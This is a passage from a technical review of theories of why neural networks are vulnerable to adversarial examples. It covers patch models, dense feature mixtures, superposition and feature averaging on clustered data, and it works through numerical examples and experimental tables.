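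Li and Li miss this because they treat the number of patches as a constant and drop it from the bound. But their condition on the data, that the sum of β³ exceeds the sum of α³, requires more than (α/β)³ weak patches for every strong one, which is too many to ignore. The adversary can add ε, which is larger than β, to each weak patch, and the total exceeds the strong feature's entire contribution. The strong-feature network therefore withstands attacks that only lower the correct class's score, but not every permitted attack.

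A different rule predicts the class whose strong feature has the greatest strength in any single patch. This rule is robust to all permitted attacks when α is greater than 2ε. Suppose α = 3, β = 1 and ε = 1.2, with one strong patch and 40 weak ones. Under attack, the greatest strength is at least 1.8 for the correct class and at most 1.2 for any other class, apart from a little noise. The sum of cubed strengths is still larger for the weak feature (40) than for the strong one (27). Such data have no trade-off, since this rule has almost no standard or robust error.

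In the simulation, α is less than 2ε. Two inputs from different classes with the same noise differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, so the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 50% in the simulation.

### The race between the two coefficients

Li and Li prove that when d is large enough, ordinary training by gradient descent from a small random start almost always reaches a network that labels every training example correctly, with standard test error close to 0 and robust test error close to 1. This theorem does not depend on the strong-feature network being robust.

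The attack in the theorem replaces the weak feature of the correct class with that of another class chosen at random. The adversary needs to know the features but not the network's weights, so the same perturbation works on any network trained this way. This agrees with the common finding that adversarial examples made for one network often work on others.

To see why the weak feature wins, write a filter for class i as

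w = Au_i + Bv_i + small remainders.

Li and Li track A and B during training. While both are small, every input to φ lies in its cubic part, and a step of gradient descent changes them by

change in A = c·A²·(sum of α³ over the strong patches)

change in B = c·B²·(sum of β³ over the weak patches).

Both lines share the factor c, which depends on the step size and on how far the network is from assigning full probability to the correct class. The strengths are cubed because the slope of φ at αA is (αA)²/ϱ², which has two factors of α, and the gradient multiplies this slope by the patch, which has a third.

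In the simulation, the single strong patch gives 2³ = 8 and the 15 weak patches give 15 × 1³ = 15. This difference has a large effect because each coefficient grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a lead keeps widening. If A and B start equal, A has grown only by a factor of about 1/(1 − 8/15) ≈ 2.1 by the time B is many times its starting value.

By then the network classifies the training examples with high confidence, and c falls towards zero. The strong feature's coefficient stops growing before the network has made much use of that feature. In the theorem, both coefficients start at about 1/√d. The weak feature's coefficient grows to the order of log d, while the strong feature's stays near 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The weights move far from their starting values, so the fragility here has a different cause than in the lazy networks studied by Wang and colleagues.

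The random initialization could in principle reverse the outcome. Each class has 100 filters in the simulation, and the filter with the largest initial coefficient for a feature leads that feature's growth. For a reversal, the strong feature's largest initial coefficient would have to be at least 15/8 times the other feature's. This is very unlikely because the largest of 100 random values varies little from one draw to the next.

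The choice of activation function matters more. If φ rose with the fifth power instead of the third, the sums would be 2⁵ = 32 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one, and the model would usually learn the strong feature from the same data. Li and Li's theorem covers higher powers only if the weak patches also have the larger sum at that power, so the result depends on both the data and the activation function.

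### How adversarial training halts the weak feature

Li and Li's version of adversarial training replaces the usual search for the worst perturbation with one large gradient step that lowers the correct class's score. It limits the change in each coordinate to ε.

The attack is weak at first because it depends on what the network has learned. In the simulation, while the filters are in the cubic range of φ, the gradient step removes

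1,000 × (sum of B³ over the filters)

from the strength of the weak feature in each patch, up to the limit of 1.2. With tiny coefficients this is close to nothing, and training proceeds as it would without an attack. The weak feature grows faster, and the network becomes accurate but not robust.

The second phase begins when the sum of B³ approaches 0.001 and no single B can be larger than 0.1. The attack now removes the full strength of 1 from every weak patch, so B stops growing. A stronger attack makes the feature's strength negative. Since φ is flat for negative inputs, the gradient is then zero, and B stays roughly constant instead of shrinking.

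The adversary also attacks the strong feature, but it can remove at most 1.2 of the feature's strength of 2. The table shows how the two growth sums change with the amount removed from each patch.

| Strength removed per patch | Weak feature: growth sum | Strong feature: growth sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the full budget, the strong feature's growth sum is only about 6% of its original value, but it never reaches zero. The strong feature's coefficient keeps growing and eventually overtakes the weak feature's.

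The weak feature stops growing only if the budget is at least 1, but a smaller budget can still change which feature grows faster. If the attack removes the same amount from both, the strong feature has the larger sum once that amount exceeds about 0.32. The weak feature would still have a head start from the first phase.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a similar reason why adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features. It considers networks that must reproduce a set of input features. Each feature the attack flips adds to the training loss, so the network can lower its loss by not representing that feature. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to explain its experiments, whereas Li and Li derive the growth of each coefficient.

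Li and Li's theorem on adversarial training states that the strong coefficient grows to order log d, the weak one stays close to zero, and the robust test error is close to 0. The claim about robust error has the same problem as the one for the strong-feature network. In the final step of the proof, Li and Li bound the wrong class's score without counting the perturbation along that class's own strong feature. Their analysis of the two phases explains how adversarial training changes the features a network learns, but it does not prove that the network is robust to every permitted perturbation.

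### The simulation and three image datasets

Li and Li trained networks on 100 synthetic examples for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In ordinary training, the weak coefficients dominated throughout. In adversarial training, the network first learned mainly the weak feature and reached perfect standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy. At about epoch 150, the weak feature began to grow more slowly, and the strong feature and robust accuracy began to rise.

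The coefficients behaved as the analysis predicts. The robust accuracy is less informative because Li and Li measured it with projected gradient descent, which can miss perturbations that cause errors. No classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 50% on these data, so any higher measurement would mean the attack had missed some.

The vectors u and v are unknown for real images, so Li and Li used the rebuilding method of Ilyas and colleagues. Images rebuilt from an ordinary network's representation stood for non-robust features, and those rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's representation stood for robust ones. Accuracy on each set measured how well a network had learned that type of feature. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

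| Dataset and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
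| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust features and raised it on the robust ones. On CIFAR-10, it mostly suppressed the non-robust features. Accuracy on them fell by 81 points, almost to chance, while accuracy on the robust features rose by less than 7 points.

Ordinary training also gave 61% accuracy on the robust features of CIFAR-10, although the theorem predicts that a network barely learns such features. This result may be compatible with the theorem, because even a small coefficient on a robust feature can determine the prediction when the image has no non-robust features. The accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the coefficient's size. The test is also partly circular, since a network is likely to recognise images built from the representation of another network trained in the same way.

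Li and Li also used the same representations to attack CIFAR-10 images. They perturbed each image to bring its representation in a reference network closer to that of an image from a target class, then tested the perturbed images on other networks. The table shows how often those networks predicted the target class.

| Attacked network and reference network | Cat to dog | Dog to cat | Car to plane | Plane to car |
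|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attacked through an ordinary network | 71.4% | 80.4% | 54.1% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked through a robust network | 11.3% | 9.6% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Adversarially trained, attacked through an ordinary network | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained, attacked through a robust network | 19.4% | 26.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Changing non-robust features fooled an ordinary network far more often than changing robust features did. Against an adversarially trained network, changing robust features worked better, though it seldom succeeded. One would expect this if adversarial training changes which features a network relies on.

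### What the perpendicular features leave out

The two coefficients grow independently because u and v are perpendicular and occur in different patches, so a filter that points along v does not respond to the strong feature. If the two directions overlapped, learning one would also change the response to the other, and perturbing the weak feature would disturb the strong one. Even when the features in the data are perpendicular, a trained filter can contain many of them at once, as the next section describes.

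Alignment with the coordinate axes is just as important under an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the strong feature kept its length but was spread evenly over all 100 coordinates of a patch. The adversary could then shift every coordinate by 1.2, which would change the feature's strength by up to 12 instead of 1.2 and easily reverse it. A feature's robustness therefore depends on how it is spread across coordinates as well as on its strength. An ℓ∞ adversary needs a much smaller budget to cancel a faint pattern across a whole image than a single bright spot of the same ℓ2 length, and a person might also notice the pattern less readily.

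The one-step attack is a further simplification. It lets Li and Li write down the perturbation at every stage of training, which they could not do for the true worst case. However, the attack only lowers the score of the correct class, so the network never trains on an input in which the adversary has added another class's strong feature. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks to future work.

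### When robustness would cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points on SVHN, but by only 0.15 points on MNIST. The patch model predicts no loss, because every input contains a strong feature that indicates the correct class, so a network can ignore the weak feature without becoming less accurate.

Standard and robust test error can trade off if some inputs lack the strong feature. In the example with α = 3, β = 1, ε = 1.2 and two equally common classes, suppose that 10% of inputs contain only weak patches. The rule that looks for the largest strong feature is still almost always right on the other 90%. On the remaining 10%, a classifier can either use the weak patches or always give the same answer.

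| Rule for inputs without a strong feature | Standard test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weak feature | 0% | 10% |
| Always predict the same class | 5% | 5% |

No classifier can have both 0% standard error and 5% robust error, because the adversary can make the weak patches look exactly as they would in the other class. The same reasoning applies to the example by Tsipras and colleagues, except that their strong feature is sometimes wrong instead of missing.

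A feature can also be present in the data but unavailable to a particular network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust networks of each of several designs and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified. There were 8,979 for a small design and 1,559 for the largest. In their patch model, these images contain a strong feature that the network cannot represent. If test images were like this too, the choice in the table would apply to the smaller network even though a larger one could avoid it. Lee and Chung's theorem is about a different consequence, that the network memorises the noise in these training images.

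Random variation in the features can create a cost even when every input contains all of them, as in the earlier Gaussian mixtures with unequal noise. Ilyas and colleagues study such a mixture with a model that estimates the mean and variance of each feature. Adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget leaves the estimated mean unchanged but replaces each noise variance s with approximately

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

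where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.04 becomes 0.19, nearly five times its true value. In the earlier example with signal components of 2 and 0.5, the weight of the less noisy component then falls from about six times that of the other component to 1.6 times, and the classifier becomes less accurate.

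## Feature mixing inside the learned weights

In Li and Li's patch model, ordinary training produces a fragile network because the network relies on a weak feature of the data. A network can also be fragile because of how it stores its features, even if each feature alone could withstand the attack. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that gradient descent can mix a little of all the other strong features into each one. Later work studies a second kind of mixing, called superposition, which arises when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

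### Sparse data and neurons with a threshold

Allen-Zhu and Li use a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few features from a long list:

x = z₁M₁ + … + z_dM_d + ξ.

The features M₁, …, M_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d coefficients z_j are non-zero, where k is less than √d. Each non-zero coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of s₁z₁ + … + s_dz_d, where the s_j are fixed numbers of similar size, so each feature that is present helps determine the label.

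When there is no noise, a linear classifier that adds up all the votes is always right. But it gives weight to all d features, so an ℓ2 attack of length about 1/√d can reverse the total by shifting each one slightly. A more robust rule ignores every coefficient smaller than 1/(2√k), so only about k features affect the score and the rule withstands any attack much shorter than 1/√k.

A two-layer ReLU network can represent this rule. Each neuron computes

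ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨w, x⟩ − b),

which is zero unless ⟨w, x⟩ is larger than the threshold b in size. Training changes only the hidden weights w, while b rises on a fixed schedule.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training does not find the robust rule. As d grows, the trained network's standard error approaches 0 while its robust error approaches 1, at a perturbation budget only slightly below 1/√k. This holds even with unlimited data, a penalty on large weights and a very long training time, so neither scarce data nor overfitting causes the robust error. As in Li and Li's patch model, the attack doesn't depend on the network's weights.

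### How the mixture forms

At the random start, some neurons happen to have a slightly larger component along one feature than along the rest. That component outgrows the others during training. Ignoring scale and small correction factors, many neurons end up as

w ≈ s_jM_j + (k/d) × (the sum of s_iM_i over all other features i).

The first term is the feature the neuron has learned, and the second is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

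The mixture grows because each gradient step adds to a neuron the inputs that activate it, multiplied by their labels. Along the direction s₁M₁ + … + s_dM_d, an input contributes an amount proportional to y(s₁z₁ + … + s_dz_d), which is never negative because y is the sign of that sum. The contributions therefore accumulate, even if each neuron starts with a single pure feature. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training does little to remove it.

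### A million tiny weights

Suppose there are 1,000,000 features and each input contains 400 of them, with coefficients of +0.05 or −0.05. The input then has length 1. Suppose also that every s_j is 1, the network has one neuron per feature, and the threshold is 0.025.

An input with 210 positive and 190 negative coefficients has the label +1. If the neurons are pure, each active one outputs +0.025 or −0.025, and the score is 0.5. With the mixture, each neuron also has a weight of 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004 on every other feature. The coefficients sum to 1, so the mixture adds only about 0.0004 to each neuron's input. Over the 400 active neurons, this raises the score by 0.16, to 0.66.

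The adversary now subtracts 0.00001 from every coefficient. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, or 1% of the input's length. It acts through a million small weights at once and lowers each neuron's input by

1,000,000 × 0.0004 × 0.00001 = 0.004.

That is too little to activate a silent neuron. But all 400 active neurons shift in the same direction, so the score falls by 1.6, to −0.94, and the prediction becomes wrong. With pure neurons, the same perturbation lowers the score by only 0.004. Even the worst perturbation of this length would lower it by just 0.2, to 0.3.

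An attack of length ε along the mixture changes the score by about εk²/√d. When ε is near 1/√k, this change is large only if k exceeds d^(1/3). Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorem for k = d^0.36, just above that threshold, so inputs with far fewer features would be safer from this ℓ2 attack.

### How adversarial training removes it

Adversarial training reverses the process that built the mixture. In the example, the coefficients sum to 1 before the attack and to −9 after it, but the label stays +1. A gradient step on the attacked input therefore reduces the mixture in the active neurons.

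Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, starting from the ordinary network, brings robust error close to 0 at a perturbation budget slightly below 1/√k. Training against a simple one-step attack is enough to protect the network against every perturbation within that budget. The weights barely change, because most of each neuron was already a robust feature. In the example, the cosine between a neuron with the mixture and a pure one is about 0.93.

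In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, most neurons in two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, kept nearly the same direction when adversarial training followed ordinary training. However, they stopped the adversarial phase for ResNet-34 once accuracy reached its earlier level, because longer training might have moved individual neurons much further. The small change in ResNet-34 is therefore partly a result of when they stopped.

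The theorem also predicts no loss of standard accuracy, since standard error cannot exceed robust error. In practice, adversarially training the ordinary ResNet-34 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 46.0% but lowered standard accuracy from 93.9% to 73.7%. Purification may explain part of the gain in robust accuracy, but the drop in standard accuracy must have another cause.

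### Why a lazy network cannot be purified

The mixture can be removed only if the hidden weights have learned individual features. Allen-Zhu and Li show this by analysing the lazy version of their network, in which the random initial weights determine which inputs activate each neuron.

They prove that every function of this kind has a robust error of at least about 1/2 under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/k¹⁰⁰, no better than always predicting the same class. The result holds even without noise, when a linear classifier has zero standard test error, and it also covers polynomials of any fixed degree. By contrast, the fully trained network is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size about 1/k^1.75 after adversarial training.

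When a neuron has learned one feature, its threshold can filter out small coefficients of that feature. A random neuron cannot do this for each coefficient separately, because its threshold applies to a blend of all of them.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' theorem on lazy training, this result holds no matter how far the weights move, so larger weights on the same random features would not help. But it applies only to sparse data.

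### More features than dimensions

The sparse coding model has one dimension for every feature, so the network could make all the features perpendicular. Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features must then overlap, and this overlap is called interference.

For example, three features can lie in a plane at angles of 120°. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and a₃, measuring the first gives

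a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2.

When only one feature is present at a time, a ReLU removes the false readings because they are negative. But an adversary can activate the second and third features together and hide the first. Superposition is therefore efficient when features are sparse, but it exposes each feature to attacks through the others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, which approximates the number of features per dimension because each stored feature has a length of about 1. They varied superposition by changing how often features were present, since networks store more features when each is rarer. They then attacked the networks with perturbations 10% as long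 as the average input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error.

Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but storing features in opposite pairs along the same axis made them less vulnerable for a time. Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks with equal weight on original and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features also seems to matter.

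*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network passes this evidence through a layer that may have fewer dimensions than there are classes.

When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. Successful attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlap between classes, but this is weaker evidence because any gradient attack on a linear network would follow nearly that direction.

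Stevinson and colleagues repeated the test on image classifiers for CIFAR-10. When information about the ten classes had to pass through two dimensions, the overlap between classes correlated strongly (0.89) with an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded but the correlation fell to 0.16. Superposition can therefore be enough to make a network vulnerable, as they conclude, but it isn't necessary.

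### Does adversarial training drop features or add them?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) proposes that superposition falls because networks drop non-robust features. It tests this with the same 100-feature reconstruction task, but multiplies 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so the attack can easily overwhelm the weak features but not the strong ones.

At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100 features, so adversarial training caused the loss.

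But the weak features were also unimportant for the task. Ignoring one adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong feature. The test therefore cannot show whether features were dropped because they are easy to attack or because dropping them adds the least error.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, with only a few active at once. The count is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of the total activity. A hundred equally active features count as 100. If one accounts for half the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, the count is about 20.

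The effect of adversarial training depended on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. On MNIST, networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even when distinguishing all ten digits. The number of features rose to as much as twice its original level in tests with two classes, but fell by up to 60% in some tests with ten.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. The rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help defend it, while one without it has to discard some features.

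The count can also rise when a network uses its existing features more evenly, without storing new ones, and it depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In some three-class tests, the count rose under mild adversarial training and fell under stronger training, a pattern Bereska and colleagues could not explain. Their results still contradict the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

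Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18, but on the larger ImageNet dataset. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as less superposition. The two findings may be compatible, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network of similar size has less spare capacity, and Bereska and colleagues would expect it to lose features. But reconstruction error and the feature count used by Bereska and colleagues are different metrics, and neither directly measures how many features a network stores.

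### Where the explanations differ

The explanations make different predictions about what adversarial training does to a network.

| Explanation | Effect on stored features | Effect on standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense mixtures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | The same features remain, with less of the others mixed in | No loss in their model |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis) | Fewer features or less interference | Falls if the network loses useful capacity |
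| Dropped non-robust features (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) | Weak features disappear | Falls if those features help predict the label |
| Spare capacity (Bereska and colleagues) | More features if there is room, fewer if not | Loss may be avoidable with enough capacity |

The two papers also seem to disagree about a network with one dimension per feature. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training still leaves it vulnerable to attack, while Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks. They differ partly because they count errors differently. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct class after the attack and exclude cases where it has changed. Allen-Zhu and Li keep the original label, although in the example the attacked coefficients sum to −9, which would give the opposite label. Their attack causes an error only if the label depends on the few large coefficients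 and not on a million tiny ones.

The sum of all the votes in a dense mixture meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label on ordinary inputs but a small attack reverses it. Allen-Zhu and Li add that gradient descent mixes this feature into neurons that could classify the inputs without it.

Evidence from a language model suggests that adversarial training reduces the number of features a model uses, though the effect is modest. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same text, one with attacks on its internal word representations and one without. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activity of the model trained with attacks with 2.65% less error. That model also had 26% fewer active features on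 a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence, where both models were more than 99% accurate.

The robust model did worse on a second task, which requires predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. It assigned 0.44 more probability to correct years than to wrong ones, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model. It also used 36% fewer features. This would be expected if adversarial training had removed useful features, but Elimadi notes that the lower count could instead reflect the weaker performance.

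## Clustered data and the averaging of features

A class often contains several distinct groups, as the class of even digits contains 0s, 2s, 4s, 6s and 8s. A network can learn to recognise each group separately or learn a single average of them all. Both kinds of network can be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs, but one that learns the average is much easier to attack. Several theorems show that gradient descent on a ReLU network leads it to learn the average, even when a robust network of similar size exists.

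### Many clusters, two labels

The cluster model has k centres, μ₁, …, μ_k, each labelled +1 or −1. Each input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise, with that centre's label. In the examples below, the centres are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, half labelled +1 and half −1.

The summing rule predicts the sign of

y₁⟨μ₁, x⟩ + … + y_k⟨μ_k, x⟩,

while the nearest-centre rule predicts the label of the centre with the largest projection ⟨μ_j, x⟩.

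At any centre, the summing rule's score has the correct sign and magnitude 1. Its weight vector has length √k, so the decision boundary is 1/√k away. Two centres are √2 apart, so the nearest-centre rule's boundary is √2/2 ≈ 0.71 away, however many clusters there are. For k = 100, the distances are 0.1 and 0.71.

With a perturbation of length 0.1, an adversary can take an input at a positive centre and lower its projection onto each of the 50 positive centres by 0.01, while raising its projection onto each of the 50 negative ones by 0.01. The projection onto the input's own centre is still 0.99 and no other exceeds 0.01, so the nearest-centre rule still classifies the input correctly. But the summing rule adds up all 100 changes, so its score falls from 1 to 0.

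Noise barely changes these distances in high dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and noise about as long as the centres, both rules have practically zero standard test error. The summing rule's robust error rises from 2% at a budget of 0.08 to 98% at 0.12, while the nearest-centre rule's robust error is still practically zero at 0.65.

Min and Vidal (2025) prove in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that the most accurate classifier for this model is in effect the nearest-centre rule when the noise in each coordinate is small. They also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at a budget of √2/2, because the adversary can move inputs from two centres with opposite labels to the point halfway between them. The nearest-centre rule is therefore close to the best possible on both errors. If a network fails at much smaller budgets, the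 cause is how it was built and trained, not a trade-off in the data.

### Why large margins favour the average

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces a fragile classifier. The theorem applies to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. It requires at least k·ln²d training examples, enough to include every cluster, and an average training loss below 1/n.

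With high probability, training then converges to a network with standard error close to 0. But a perturbation of length on the order of 1/√k changes the network's prediction on almost every input, provided each label has a fixed share of the clusters. The same perturbation, up to sign, works for every input and every network that training could converge to. The theorem holds for any width, so adding neurons does not help. Frei and colleagues also construct a network with one neuron per cluster that is accurate and withstands perturbations of up to 1/8 of the centres' length.

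The fragility comes from the way training treats the size of the weights. If every weight and bias in the network doubles, the score quadruples but the prediction stays the same. Once the network classifies all the training examples correctly, it can therefore keep lowering the loss by growing its weights. What matters is the direction in which they grow. By a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, this direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

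minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. This is the implicit bias towards large margins. It favours networks whose scores are large relative to their weights. In a linear classifier without a threshold, such a solution also keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. In a ReLU network it need not.

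Suppose there are 100 training examples, one at each centre. For each type of network, the table gives the smallest ½‖θ‖² that allows a score of 1 on every example, and the resulting distance from a centre to the boundary.

| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, one for each class average | 14 | 0.10 |
| One neuron per centre | 100 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per centre, active only above a projection of 1/2 | 224 | 0.50 |

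The averaging network needs a smaller total weight norm because it uses one neuron for 50 centres. The sum of 50 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √50 ≈ 7.1, and a neuron with this sum as its weight vector can give all 50 examples a score of 1. Separate neurons for the same class need weight vectors whose lengths add up to 50.

The middle row shows that separate neurons are not enough for robustness. An adversary can slightly activate all 50 neurons of the other class, and their outputs add up. A threshold prevents this by keeping each neuron's output at zero until the input is close to its centre, but it further increases the network's complexity.

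Training may reach a stationary point that does not minimize the weight norm, so Frei and colleagues base their proof on the fact that, at any stationary point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. They show that the total weight in these sums is of the same order for every cluster. The network's score is then of order 1, and moving an input against all the cluster centres at once changes the score at a rate of order √k, so a distance of order 1/√k is enough to reverse its sign.

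If the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust given the same training set, so the scarcity of training data does not explain the lack of robustness.

The theorem's conditions are strict if taken literally. The cosine between any two centres must be below 1/(10k). With 100 perpendicular centres, the input needs more than 8 billion dimensions if the noise is as long as the centres, but 44,000 are enough if the noise is about 0.5% as long. The geometry of the summing rule requires nothing nearly this strict, so the conditions probably reflect the proof technique more than the phenomenon.

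### What each neuron learns

Frei and colleagues prove that the final network is fragile but don't determine its weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) determine them in *Feature Averaging* for a ReLU network with fixed output weights and a very small random start, trained on clusters with perpendicular centres. Every neuron with a positive output weight converges to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and every neuron with a negative output weight to the same multiple of the sum of the negative ones. The standard error approaches 0, and the robust error approaches 1 at a budget of order 1/√k.

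The noise vectors in this model have the same length as the cluster centres, so each neuron is initially active on some examples from every cluster. A gradient step on a positive neuron adds the positive examples among these and subtracts the negative ones. The neuron soon points towards all the positive centres and away from the negative ones. If one cluster has a smaller share of the weights than the others, its examples have lower scores and higher losses, so they contribute more to the next step, which evens out the shares.

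In Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, one feature dominates each neuron and the others add small amounts. With clustered data, every centre in the class has nearly the same weight in a neuron, so the neuron does not distinguish between the clusters in that class.

With k clusters, the theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. Yet Li and colleagues found the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. They also found it after retraining the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network to separate the first five classes from the other five. Each neuron had roughly equal cosines with the average representations of all five classes on its side.

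### Training on cluster labels

The network averages features because the training labels don't require it to distinguish clusters within a class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the cluster instead. It has a separate group of neurons for each cluster and converts the groups' outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. To predict the original label, it compares the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones.

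Each neuron now converges to a single centre. Examples from other clusters in the same class push the neuron away from their own centres instead of pulling it towards them. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier withstands attacks up to a constant fraction of the centres' length, however many clusters there are. The softmax acts much like a threshold, because the largest output dominates the probabilities and many small outputs no longer add up to a wrong answer.

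Training on cluster labels does not guarantee robustness. If each neuron points along its own cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class, the network still classifies every cluster correctly, but with 100 clusters an attack of length 0.2 can change the predicted class. Gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this solution, so robustness depends on the training algorithm as well as the labels.

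Li and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18 networks that classified MNIST digits as odd or even, or CIFAR-10 images as belonging to the first five classes or the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust than those trained on two.

The experiments, however, got a two-class answer from the ten-class networks by summing the raw outputs for each side instead of the softmax probabilities. In the cluster model with ten centres and one neuron per centre, summing raw outputs puts the boundary at a distance of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for averaging and nearly 0.71 for summing probabilities. The experiments may therefore understate the benefit of finer labels.

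### Changing the activation function

Cluster labels are often unavailable. In an earlier paper, *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal propose keeping the two class labels and changing the activation function. In their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, a neuron with output weight v contributes

v·ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

When p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x, so the neuron responds weakly unless the two are closely aligned. The average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them, so with p = 3, a neuron pointing along this average produces 2% of its ordinary output for an input at any of these centres.

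This reverses which network needs the smaller weight norm in the earlier example. With p = 3, the averaging network needs a ½‖θ‖² of 707, while the network with one neuron per centre still needs 100. The two values are equal at p = 2. A preference for small weights can thus favour either solution, depending on the activation function. The higher power also removes the need for a threshold, because it makes small activations negligible. With p of 2 or more, the network with one neuron per centre has its boundary at a distance of 0.71.

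Training from a small start has the same turning point. Let c_j be the cosine between a positive neuron and the positive centre μ_j. Early in training, each centre with a positive c_j pulls the neuron towards itself with a strength proportional to c_j^(p−1). Suppose two of these cosines are 0.6 and 0.3:

- With p = 1, both centres pull equally hard, so the smaller cosine catches up and the neuron approaches the average.
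- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 2:1, like the cosines, so neither centre gains on the other.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 4:1, so the closer centre pulls ahead and eventually captures the neuron.

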